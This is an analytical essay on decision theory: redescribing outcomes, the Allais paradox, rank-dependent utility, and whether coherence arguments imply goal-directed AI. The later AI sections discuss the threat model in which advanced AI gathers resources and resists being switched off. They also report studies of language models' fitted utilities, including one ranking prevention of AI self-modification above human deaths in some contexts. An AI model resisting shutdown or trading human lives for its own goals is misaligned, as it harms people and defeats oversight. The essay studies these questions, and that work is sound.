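Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies the same method to an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His best explanation is that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. But if we split "Fiat" by what he turned down, Herb can rank "Fiat instead of Renault" first, Renault second, Volkswagen third, and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" last. His preferences are then transitive too.

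Redescribing the outcomes can make any choices between pairs of options fit a utility function. We can label each option with its alternative, as in "A when B was the alternative", then assign 1 to each option the person chooses and 0 to each one they reject. Transitivity concerns comparisons that share an outcome, and each labelled outcome appears in only one comparison, so nobody can violate it.

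Philosophers call this the emptiness problem. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if nothing limits how we interpret the consequences of a choice, we can always make the axioms true, and the theory then "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*). We can't use an empty theory to predict what Herb will buy or to show that he has made a mistake.

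### The Allais gambles

Independence faces the same problem, and the usual example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Suppose someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
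| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D to C. To see that no utility function fits both preferences, set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and write v for the utility of $5 million. If A is better than B, then

1 > 0.10v + 0.89,

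which means that 0.11 > 0.10v. But if D is better than C, then 0.10v > 0.11. Both can't be true, whatever v is.

The table also shows that the axiom at fault is the one that says a prize shared by two options makes no difference to the choice between them. A and B give the same prize on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D.

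Allais thought that a reasonable person could make the popular choices. A is certain to make someone a millionaire, and a prudent person might refuse to take even a small risk of getting nothing instead. With C or D, the person will probably get nothing anyway, so they may as well try for the larger prize. He also argued that one chance in a hundred of getting nothing matters more when it is the only such chance, as in B, than when it is added to 89 others, as in D.

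Strictly speaking, using an urn changes which axiom is at stake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ranked lotteries, which specify the probabilities of outcomes but not the events that produce them. When the outcome depends on which ball is drawn, the relevant condition is Savage's sure-thing principle, that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on the results they share. Baccelli and Mongin point out that independence requires more than this, but they use the urn because philosophers usually discuss the example that way.

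### Zero with regret

A defender of expected utility can deny that ball 11 has the same result under B and D. Someone who chose B and got nothing will regret giving up a certain million, which someone who chose D was never offered.

Suppose we therefore call the result of ball 11 under B "nothing, with regret", and give it a utility of r. If v is 1.5 and r is −5, the expected utilities are 1 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.15 for D, which fits the popular choices. But with v at 1.5, r must be below −4, which makes the regret more than four times as bad as a million dollars is good. If v is only 1.2, any r below −1 will do.

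After the relabelling, the popular choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle, but only because the principle no longer applies to them. It links the two choices if changing only the shared prize on balls 12–100 turns A and B into C and D. Now B and D also differ on ball 11, which gives "nothing, with regret" in B and plain "nothing" in D. The principle would therefore allow any combination of choices, including the popular one. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the drawback in 1968, writing that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

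Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, doubt that the zero outcomes in B and D differ. They divide each gamble into two stages. Both gambles give an 11 per cent chance of entering a second draw, which pays $5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. A player who doesn't enter the second draw gets $1 million under B and nothing under D. A player who enters it and loses has just missed the same prize at the same odds under either gamble, so it is unclear why losing should feel bad under only one of them.

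The argument assumes that what might have happened earlier no longer matters. Machina's mother rejects that assumption when she refuses to toss the coin again. The player who chose B could have had a million for certain, and at the second draw may still mind having given it up. But Mongin and Baccelli show that the missed $5 million alone can't justify the label.

### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

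Several philosophers have looked for a rule that lets Maurice split "home" without letting Herb split "Fiat". Baccelli and Mongin discuss three, following a survey by the philosopher Lara Buchak:

- Broome treats two outcomes as distinct exactly when something about them could justify a rational person in preferring one to the other.
- James Dreier counts them as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.
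- Philip Pettit counts them as different if and only if they differ in a property that the agent wants or dislikes.

Under Broome's rule, Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes if turning down mountaineering really is cowardly, because cowardice makes staying at home worse. Someone facing Allais's gambles may split "nothing" if it is rational to prefer getting nothing without regret to getting nothing with regret. Herb can't split "Fiat", because what else he could have bought doesn't affect his return.

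It is hard to know which differences count. Filipović gives Maurice another reason for preferring mountaineering to home. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To apply Broome's rule, we have to know whether feeling silly makes it rational to distinguish the outcomes, but that is the question we wanted to use the rule to answer.

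Dreier objects that Broome's rule is based on reasons a person could have, not the reasons they do have. Somebody might have Maurice's cycle of preferences without ever thinking about cowardice, and would then be intransitive by accident. We shouldn't excuse them by inventing a preference on their behalf. Baccelli and Mongin agree, but think Broome's rule is still useful when we can't ask people what they care about. In an example from Amartya Sen, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. We can see without asking them that the offer of cocaine has changed what it means to go there for tea.

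Schwarz makes a different objection in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but a woman prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule, x and y are the same outcome, with one utility, so by paying she fails to maximise her utility. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she is doing exactly what she should do given what she wants, and if anything is irrational, it is her desire. A follower of Broome could answer that a theory of rationality ought to criticise her for something, but that doesn't explain why the criticism should be that she failed to maximise utility.

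Dreier's own rule lets Maurice split "home" into two outcomes, home with cowardice and home without it, if he actually minds being a coward. Dreier adds a test to stop the axiom from becoming empty. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so by transitivity he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all.

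Herb can pass this test as well. Filipović sees no reason why Herb shouldn't sincerely say that he would prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen if he could somehow choose between them. Herb's preferences about real investments are still circular. Dreier could accept that Herb is consistent, just strange. But if everyone with circular preferences can add suitable preferences about imaginary choices, only people who haven't thought of doing so will fail the test.

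The rule is also hard to apply to Allais's gambles. People can tell us that they would have regretted choosing B. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people can tell us whether they see winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different outcomes, because regret could influence a choice in other ways. Baccelli and Mongin still prefer Dreier's rule to the other two, since it concerns the person whose choices we are judging.

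Pettit's rule allows the split in both examples, because people dislike cowardice and regret. Baccelli and Mongin suspect it isn't separate from Dreier's rule. The properties a person likes and dislikes are the reasons for their preferences, so a theorist who looks for either should arrive at the same description. The rules could disagree if two properties cancelled out. Suppose Maurice dislikes the cowardice of refusing to climb exactly as much as he likes sparing his mother the worry. Pettit would count two ways of staying at home and Dreier only one, but both ways would have the same utility, so the ranking wouldn't change.

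Pettit's rule does little to exclude the property Herb dislikes, that of being bought instead of Volkswagen. We could exclude properties that merely mention the alternative, but Filipović imagines Herb explaining that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This is a terrible reason for choosing shares, but it is at least a claim about the companies. To reject it, we have to judge whether Herb's reasons are good, which brings us back to Broome's rule.

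### Can a formal theory stand alone?

Broome thinks the emptiness problem refutes a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he divides followers of David Hume into two groups. Extreme Humeans think no preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans think no single preference is irrational, but some combinations are, such as cyclic ones. On the moderate view, rationality is purely formal, because it requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't require any particular preference.

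Broome argues that the moderate Humean view is unstable. Transitivity rules out a pattern of choices only if we limit how people may split outcomes. Refusing Herb's split means requiring him to be indifferent between "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". This makes a preference between the two irrational whatever else Herb prefers, which a Humean can't accept. Moderate Humeans must therefore either allow any pattern of choices, as extreme Humeans do, or accept that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

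Hadrien Mamou replies in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) that decision theorists don't have to judge how people split outcomes. They start from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and ask whether the agent's preferences are consistent given that description. Maurice may say he sees three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete. He is irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Mamou leaves the choice between lists to a separate theory of representation, which he hopes others will develop.

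He illustrates this division of labour with an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people. Most participants would rather save 200 people for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. But most would also rather take a one-third chance that nobody dies than accept 400 certain deaths. Psychologists call these answers inconsistent because the numbers of survivors are the same in both questions. They can say this only if they have already decided that being saved and not dying are the same outcome.

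Mamou is right that the axioms have content once somebody supplies a complete description, but Herb is still a problem for the moderate Humean. As Filipović observes, it matters a great deal to Herb whether the alternative is Renault or Volkswagen, so his complete description includes both versions of "Fiat", and he counts as consistent. A theory of representation could count him as inconsistent only by restricting what he may care about. Mamou admits that Broome's conclusion might return at that stage, before the axioms are applied.

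Fine descriptions also weaken the usual practical argument for the axioms. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering holiday. He pays a seller $10 to exchange it for Rome, then another $10 to stay at home instead. The seller then offers him mountaineering again. Refusing would be cowardly, so he pays another $10 and is back where he started with $30 less. His preferences over the four outcomes are transitive, yet he has lost money in the way that intransitive people supposedly do.

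Broome answers that the seller cheated. By offering mountaineering again, the seller turned home without cowardice into home with cowardice, which is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects this answer, because the seller knew nothing that Maurice didn't. He argues that defenders of the Humean view must either accept Broome's limits on what people may care about or keep Mamou's complete descriptions and lose this argument for the axioms.

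The argument does work for outcomes that stay the same whatever else is available. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, and he builds his exchanges from these. Someone with cyclic preferences among such outcomes could lose money. But Maurice has no such cycle, and nobody can sell him "home without cowardice" while also offering him a mountaineering trip.

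In his 2024 article, Filipović recommends going back to the coarse list of home, Rome and mountaineering, which keeps transitivity meaningful, and accepting that rational people sometimes violate it. If Maurice finds all three acceptable, he can take whichever someone offers him first and never go round the cycle. Filipović also cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited them this way.

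### Baccelli and Mongin's test

For Baccelli and Mongin, all three rules miss the main faults of redescription. They make three separate charges against the story about regret.

The story is incomplete because it includes regret in only one cell of the table. Someone who chose A will also feel regret if the ball is one of the first ten, since B would have paid $5 million. Once we fill in every cell, the result depends on how the regrets balance.

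Redescribing the outcomes is also logically trivial. In science, we don't explain a failed prediction by showing that the conditions of the law weren't met. Similarly, Baccelli and Mongin think the principle should imply that a person who prefers A to B also prefers D to C. It isn't enough for the principle to permit these popular choices because it doesn't apply to them. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed that "nothing, with regret" was a different outcome from "nothing".

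Finally, the story is isolated from the detailed theories of regret and disappointment that economists have developed. Philosophers who mention these feelings should check what the theories predict. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose developing the redescription with the best available theory of the feeling, then checking whether it both produces the popular choices and preserves the axiom.

The table applies two such theories, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.5 for $5 million. A person's regret is the difference between the utility they got and the utility the other option would have given them if the same ball had been drawn. Disappointment depends on how a prize compares with the other possible prizes of the same option. Here it subtracts 0.1 from the utility whenever the prize is below the option's average, which is $1 million for A, $1.39 million for B, $0.11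 million for C and $0.5 million for D.

| Option | Expected utility | Largest possible regret | Expected utility after disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1.04 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.15 | 1 | 0.06 |

Someone who minimizes their largest possible regret will choose A over B, but also C over D. The regrets are the same in the two choices because, within each choice, both options pay the same on balls 12–100. Baccelli and Mongin find that more sophisticated theories of regret give the same result if they compare options ball by ball. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory can produce the popular choices, but only by assuming a separate draw for each option, so that someone who loses with D doesn't know whether C would have paid.

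Disappointment produces the popular choices, as the last column shows. (Baccelli and Mongin's illustration ranks options by their worst result, and by their figures it should favour C over D, because getting nothing is less disappointing when the average prize is $0.11 million than when it is $0.5 million.) But a person who takes disappointment into account violates the sure-thing principle for amounts of money, because the prize on balls 12–100 affects the average and so how disappointing the other prizes are.

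Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the Allais case fails their test, because theories of regret preserve the principle without explaining the choices, while theories of disappointment do the reverse. A defender can correctly reply that the numbers in the last column are still expected utilities if we count "$1 million, with disappointment" as an outcome. But A and B then no longer share a prize on balls 12–100, since a million is disappointing under B and not under A. The principle is preserved only because it no longer applies to the choice, so the charge of triviality returns.

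Redescription works better in other examples. Sen describes a polite person who takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the small slice when only the small and the medium are left. Economists have a theory of choice under social norms that covers such cases, so the explanation is neither incomplete nor isolated, though the threatened axiom still holds only trivially. Redescription is most successful for Ellsberg's urn, where theorists describe the urn's possible contents separately from the draw and apply expected utility to each. Baccelli and Mongin think this genuinely explains people's choices. But it redescribes the states of the world more than the outcomes, and gives up expected utility for the two kinds of uncertainty taken together.

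### In defence of redescription

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely about words. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods such as money. Philosophers who use expected utility mostly want a general account of how people should act given their beliefs and whatever goals they have. In that account, utility must reflect everything the person ultimately cares about, including politeness, safety and regret. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory, and regards this as a virtue.

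Schwarz also denies that redescription is ad hoc. One systematic approach identifies an outcome with a complete possible world, containing everything that would be true if the person chose that option. Any regret the person would feel is therefore already part of the outcome. Schwarz asks why outcomes should be described as amounts of money by default, so that mentioning anything else counts as "redescribing" them.

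This is a good answer to the charge of incompleteness, but it implies that the charge of triviality is correct. Complete worlds specify which options the person turned down, so neither Maurice's cycle nor Herb's can violate transitivity. Schwarz can still criticise Herb's desires, but not by appealing to the axioms.

The philosopher Richard Bradley is less permissive. He and Stefánsson let the desirability of a result depend on what would have happened otherwise. In Allais's case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person can consider getting nothing worse if they turned down a guaranteed prize than if no prize was guaranteed. This replaces the single relabelled zero with a general theory that also covers Diamond's coin toss. Mongin and Baccelli reply that the established theories of regret and disappointment include these feelings in how they evaluate outcomes, without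 redescribing the outcomes themselves. They think it would be quite impractical to build such theories on outcomes like "nothing, with regret".

### Changing the decision rule

Buchak keeps the prizes as outcomes and changes how we combine their utilities. Hers is a rank-dependent theory like the one we applied to the kidney, which weights each possible improvement on the worst outcome by a function r of its probability. With r(p) = p² again, and the same utilities for the prizes as before, the four options have these values:

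- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015.

A is better than B, and D is better than C. Squaring reduces the weight of a 99 per cent chance of at least a million only slightly, but enough to make certainty more attractive. The chances of 10 and 11 per cent both shrink to about 1 per cent, so the larger prize makes D better than C. Buchak interprets r as how much a person cares about what happens in the better cases compared with the worse ones. Two people can therefore value money in the same way and still differ in how much risk they will take.

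Buchak's explanation doesn't need regret. She openly gives up the sure-thing principle, so she has to answer those who find it compelling and those who object that people who violate it will sometimes reject free information or abandon their plans.

Richard Pettigrew showed in 2015 that we can restate Buchak's theory as expected utility with finer outcomes. Schwarz cites this result when he suggests that even economists could keep the simple rule and restrict the utility function instead. For example, we can restate B by assigning utilities of 1.09 to "$1 million from B", 0.15 to "$5 million from B" and 0 to "nothing from B". The expected utility is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.15, which is 0.985 again.

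But these utilities are strange, because winning $5 million from B is worth less than winning $1 million from it. We could avoid this by giving every result of B a utility of 0.985, but then it wouldn't matter which prize the person won. Many other assignments would also fit the choices. So we can't determine from the choices alone how the value of a gamble divides among its results, just as Broome couldn't determine from the value of a life how to disperse it among moments. Buchak's original version is easier to interpret because it assigns one utility to each prize.

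The two versions rank all gambles for money the same way. Each rules out some rankings because Buchak requires r to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling. If we allowed an arbitrary utility for every combination of a prize and a gamble, we could fit any ranking of gambles.

### What a choice can refute

The axioms don't specify what counts as the same outcome, so a choice can refute them only in combination with a description of the outcomes that we fixed before seeing the choice. If we decide in advance that Maurice's outcomes are home, Rome and mountaineering, then his three choices force us to give up either transitivity or that list of outcomes.

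A finer description can be refutable too, depending on how we distinguish outcomes. Labels such as "home when mountaineering was the alternative" rule out no pattern of choices, since no other choice could involve the same outcome. "Home with cowardice" is more useful, because whether staying home involves cowardice could change while the options stay the same. Suppose Maurice has just won a medal for a mountain rescue and no longer thinks that staying home would make him a coward. He can now choose between mountaineering and home without cowardice, a choice Dreier could only ask him to imagine. If he is otherwise unchanged and still goes mountaineering, his preferences are cyclic even on the finer description.

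We can test the story about regret in a similar way. Suppose an outcome consists of the prize and whether the person knows that the other option would have paid more. We then announce the number of the ball after every draw. Under both B and D, a person who gets nothing on ball 11 now knows that they missed $1 million. Under both A and C, a person who wins $1 million on one of the first ten balls knows that they missed $5 million. On the remaining balls, the two options in each pair pay the same. The sure-thing principle therefore applies again, and anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

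If people still choose A and D, a defender of the axiom could add that giving up a certain million hurts more than giving up an uncertain one. That may well be true, but it is a new description of the outcomes, and it can support the axiom only if it leads to a new prediction.

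## The twitching agent and the claim that all behaviour maximises utility

Splitting outcomes made Maurice's choices transitive. If we go further and treat each complete history as a separate outcome, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew attention to this in 2018, using a construction that others had published earlier. An agent's policy picks an action after every possible history. Let

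U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up these scores over all the agent's steps. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches aimlessly for 100 steps. It scores 100, and any other behaviour would score less, so the robot maximises utility. If a random number generator controls the twitches, we can count its readings as part of the history. And if we rank lotteries over histories by their expected scores, the ranking satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

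The construction needs a small change if the task can end early. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at once, but to twitch if it is still on. Switching off scores 1. Staying on scores 0 for the first step, but twitching twice afterwards scores 2, so the robot's policy isn't the best. We can fix this by giving no points after the first departure from the policy.

The total is a sum over steps, but each score may depend on the whole history, so the total needn't be an additive representation. A robot that always makes the same twitch does have one, since we can count its twitches. The robot's behaviour still depends on how the sum weights them. An agent that wanted as many twitches as possible might stop for a step to recharge its battery, because giving up one twitch could allow hundreds more. But if each step counts for a third as much as the one before, a twitch now is worth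 1 and all later twitches together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the agent never stops to recharge.

### What Shah was arguing against

Some researchers had argued that advanced AI will pursue goals because it will be coherent, meaning that its choices will satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They reasoned that a very capable AI would notice and correct any inconsistency that we could notice, such as paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, so to us it would look like an agent that maximises expected utility. They expected such an agent to gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off, because both help with almost any goal. If its goal differed even slightly from ours, they argued, the result could be catastrophic.

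Shah argues that an agent can maximise utility without pursuing goals. The twitching robot does so, and it does not gather anything or resist anyone. A slightly wrong utility function is also not always dangerous. If the function mistakenly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. Shah adds that in a world without chance the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and it would be very odd if transitivity alone implied that AI will take over.

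Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems with goals, because such systems are useful, and objects only to deriving this from a theorem. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

### Preferences inside the agent

An outside observer can describe any behaviour as coherent, but the agent may have preferences that its behaviour fails to serve. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a digital assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and can't attend the morning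 classes.

The assistant may have wanted that exact sequence of deals, or it may just like agreeing with salespeople. But if it has a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, its designers have a reason to change it, and competition may favour assistants that waste less. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

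She also thinks that correcting an inconsistency will usually leave an agent much the same but less conflicted. If it will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one precise series of trades. Since consistent agents don't undo their own work, she expects them to pursue goals more effectively on average. She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure towards consistency is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make Allais's choices.

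This is a good answer to Shah if we have evidence of the agent's preferences besides the behaviour we are trying to explain, such as its code or what it does in other situations. Without that evidence, we can always explain the assistant's behaviour by supposing that it likes salespeople. The pressure is also only towards consistency. A machine that wants Ann and Bob to take turns wastes nothing by its own standards, so it has no reason to replace its goal with a sum over days.

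### States instead of histories

Someone who flies to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they began. That is a mistake if they care only about where they are and how much money they have, but not if they care about the history, including the time they spent in Paris. Defenders of coherence arguments often reply to Shah that they meant utility over states of the world at a particular time. Under that definition, the twitching robot's exact series of twitches adds nothing to its utility.

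Shah answers that the theorem doesn't supply this restriction, because it applies to whatever set of outcomes we choose. Even restricting outcomes to states may not be enough. A complete state of the world includes memories, photographs and bank records, so a utility function over states can still assign higher utility to one particular past. To prevent this, we would have to describe states only by coarse features such as money and location, which would also rule out people who care about keeping promises or taking turns.

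The restriction might come from training. If developers reward a program for results, one that runs in circles will score badly, so they will end up with a program that doesn't run in circles. This is a sensible reason to expect some AI systems to pursue results, and Shah accepts reasons of this kind. But it doesn't depend on the theorem, and it might not hold for a system trained another way.

### A theorem about the final state

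*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the restriction. Its agent moves from state to state in a world without chance, and only the final state has value. Some policies are then optimal only if every possible final state has the same value, which would make every policy optimal.

Suppose a robot can move from any room in a house to any other at each step, but always stays in whichever room it starts in. If one room were worth more than another, a robot that started in the worse room should move to the better one, so staying put is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. The same is true of a robot that twitches on the spot when it could go elsewhere.

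If an optimal policy leads to A from one starting point and B from another, and both A and B were reachable from each starting point, then A and B must have equal value. These equalities can form chains, so if A has the same value as B, and B the same value as C, then A and C have equal value too. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such chains connect all the final states exactly when the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value.

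Wentworth and Lorell stress that the theorem depends on giving no rewards before the end. If we could choose earlier rewards freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding what it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything later. Suppose the rooms are worth between 0 and 5 at the end, but the robot gets 10 for each step in which it stays put. By moving, it gives up 10 and gains at most 5. They conclude that coherence restricts agents trying to influence the distant future, but does little to restrict agents that care mainly about what they are doing now.

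The theorem answers the charge that maximising utility never rules anything out, but it also assumes coarse states. If each state contained a complete record of the past, two different starting points could never lead to the same final state. The robot could then never choose inconsistently between final states, and we could make any policy optimal by assigning utility 1 to the final states it reaches and 0 to the rest. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real AI system cares mostly about coarse features of the distant future.

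### Does an incoherent agent lose anything?

The original argument also assumed that agents who don't maximise expected utility must choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite for this claim don't prove it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, proved nothing about what happens to agents who violate their axioms. People also cite the complete class theorem from statistics, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

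Thornley's main example is a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They don't prefer either to the other, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer it. If they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg, so their preferences are incomplete and have no expected-utility representation. They seem open to exploitation, since they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone.

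They can protect themselves by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never forces them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades they will be offered.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* insists that the cited theorems do concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems reasonable. The first point is mostly about the word "coherence", since Thornley accepts that the theorems are true. Wentworth and Lorell argue more convincingly that an agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose, and that we can check its choices for consistency.

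The owner of the egg fails that check. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, they keep the album when offered the egg alone. Without that history, they might take the egg over the album. If value depends only on what they end up with, the egg and the album must be equally good. They might also choose either way between the album and the egg with a dollar, so those must be equally good too. But then the dollar is worth nothing, although they prefer the egg with it. No values for final possessions fit these choices, yet the person has lost nothing they care about, so Thornley is right that incoherence need not lead to a loss.

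### Testing a fixed list of outcomes

We can test whether a system's choices fit a utility function if we fix the outcomes first. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also reversed the order of the options because a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter every time.

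They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the pairs and tested them on others.

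The models could have failed this test. A description such as "You receive a kayak" doesn't mention the alternative, so a model could easily have preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak. If it had chosen at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would have formed a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Utilities also fitted the preferences of more capable models better.

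Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility by adding lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to the list of outcomes. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. Transitivity alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the fitted scale depends on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, and no theorem shows that a lottery's utility on such a scale must equal that average.

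They also found signs that models value some situations for what they lead to. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting points, which led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. For example, if the chances of the good ending are 70 and 20 per cent, and the good and bad endings are worth 1 and 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, which disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

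### Do the utilities last?

The study found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such rates by fitting the curve a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. This curve can turn a small preference into a large ratio. If a is 0.2 for both countries and their values of b differ by 0.46, the rate is e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten to one. Yet if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 68 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal.

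*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to take a side, but consistently valued lives equally when it could give a neutral answer, which supports reading the result as a lean. Mazeika's team averaged over both orders of the options. This removes the effect of a habit of always answering "A", but it can't show whether a model would rather not choose.

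Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the task in which the choice arose. Sometimes the model was writing, for example, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script, and sometimes it was given only the question. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

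Exchange rates were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at 0 in every context so they could compare ratios. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In school essays, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

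We could keep the utility function by including the context in each outcome, so that preventing a death in a school essay and preventing one in a news article count as different outcomes. That may describe these models accurately. But we would have to give up the claim that a model has one set of utilities wherever people use it, and we could predict nothing about a new context until we said how context matters.

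In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the good fit and then tested whether models would work for what they preferred. Across seven models and four kinds of outcome, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entries.

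When the prize was an outcome the model ranked highly, its work beat work for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. A direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent, so the models could do better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers don't show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other settings. Their result supports Shah's distinction between having a utility function that fits and having a goal, and here the utility function also made successful predictions.

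Other tests found more inconsistency in the choices themselves. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) presented 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied the stakes and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted most of the choices, but no model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out a separate test for each of the four axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) tested the same axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering. It also points out that continuity can't fail in a finite list of options, so no list of 500 outcomes could test it.

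### Sums over lives and months

If each life saved added the same amount of utility however many others were saved, utility would rise in a straight line with N. The logarithmic curve is evidence against such a sum, because on it going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

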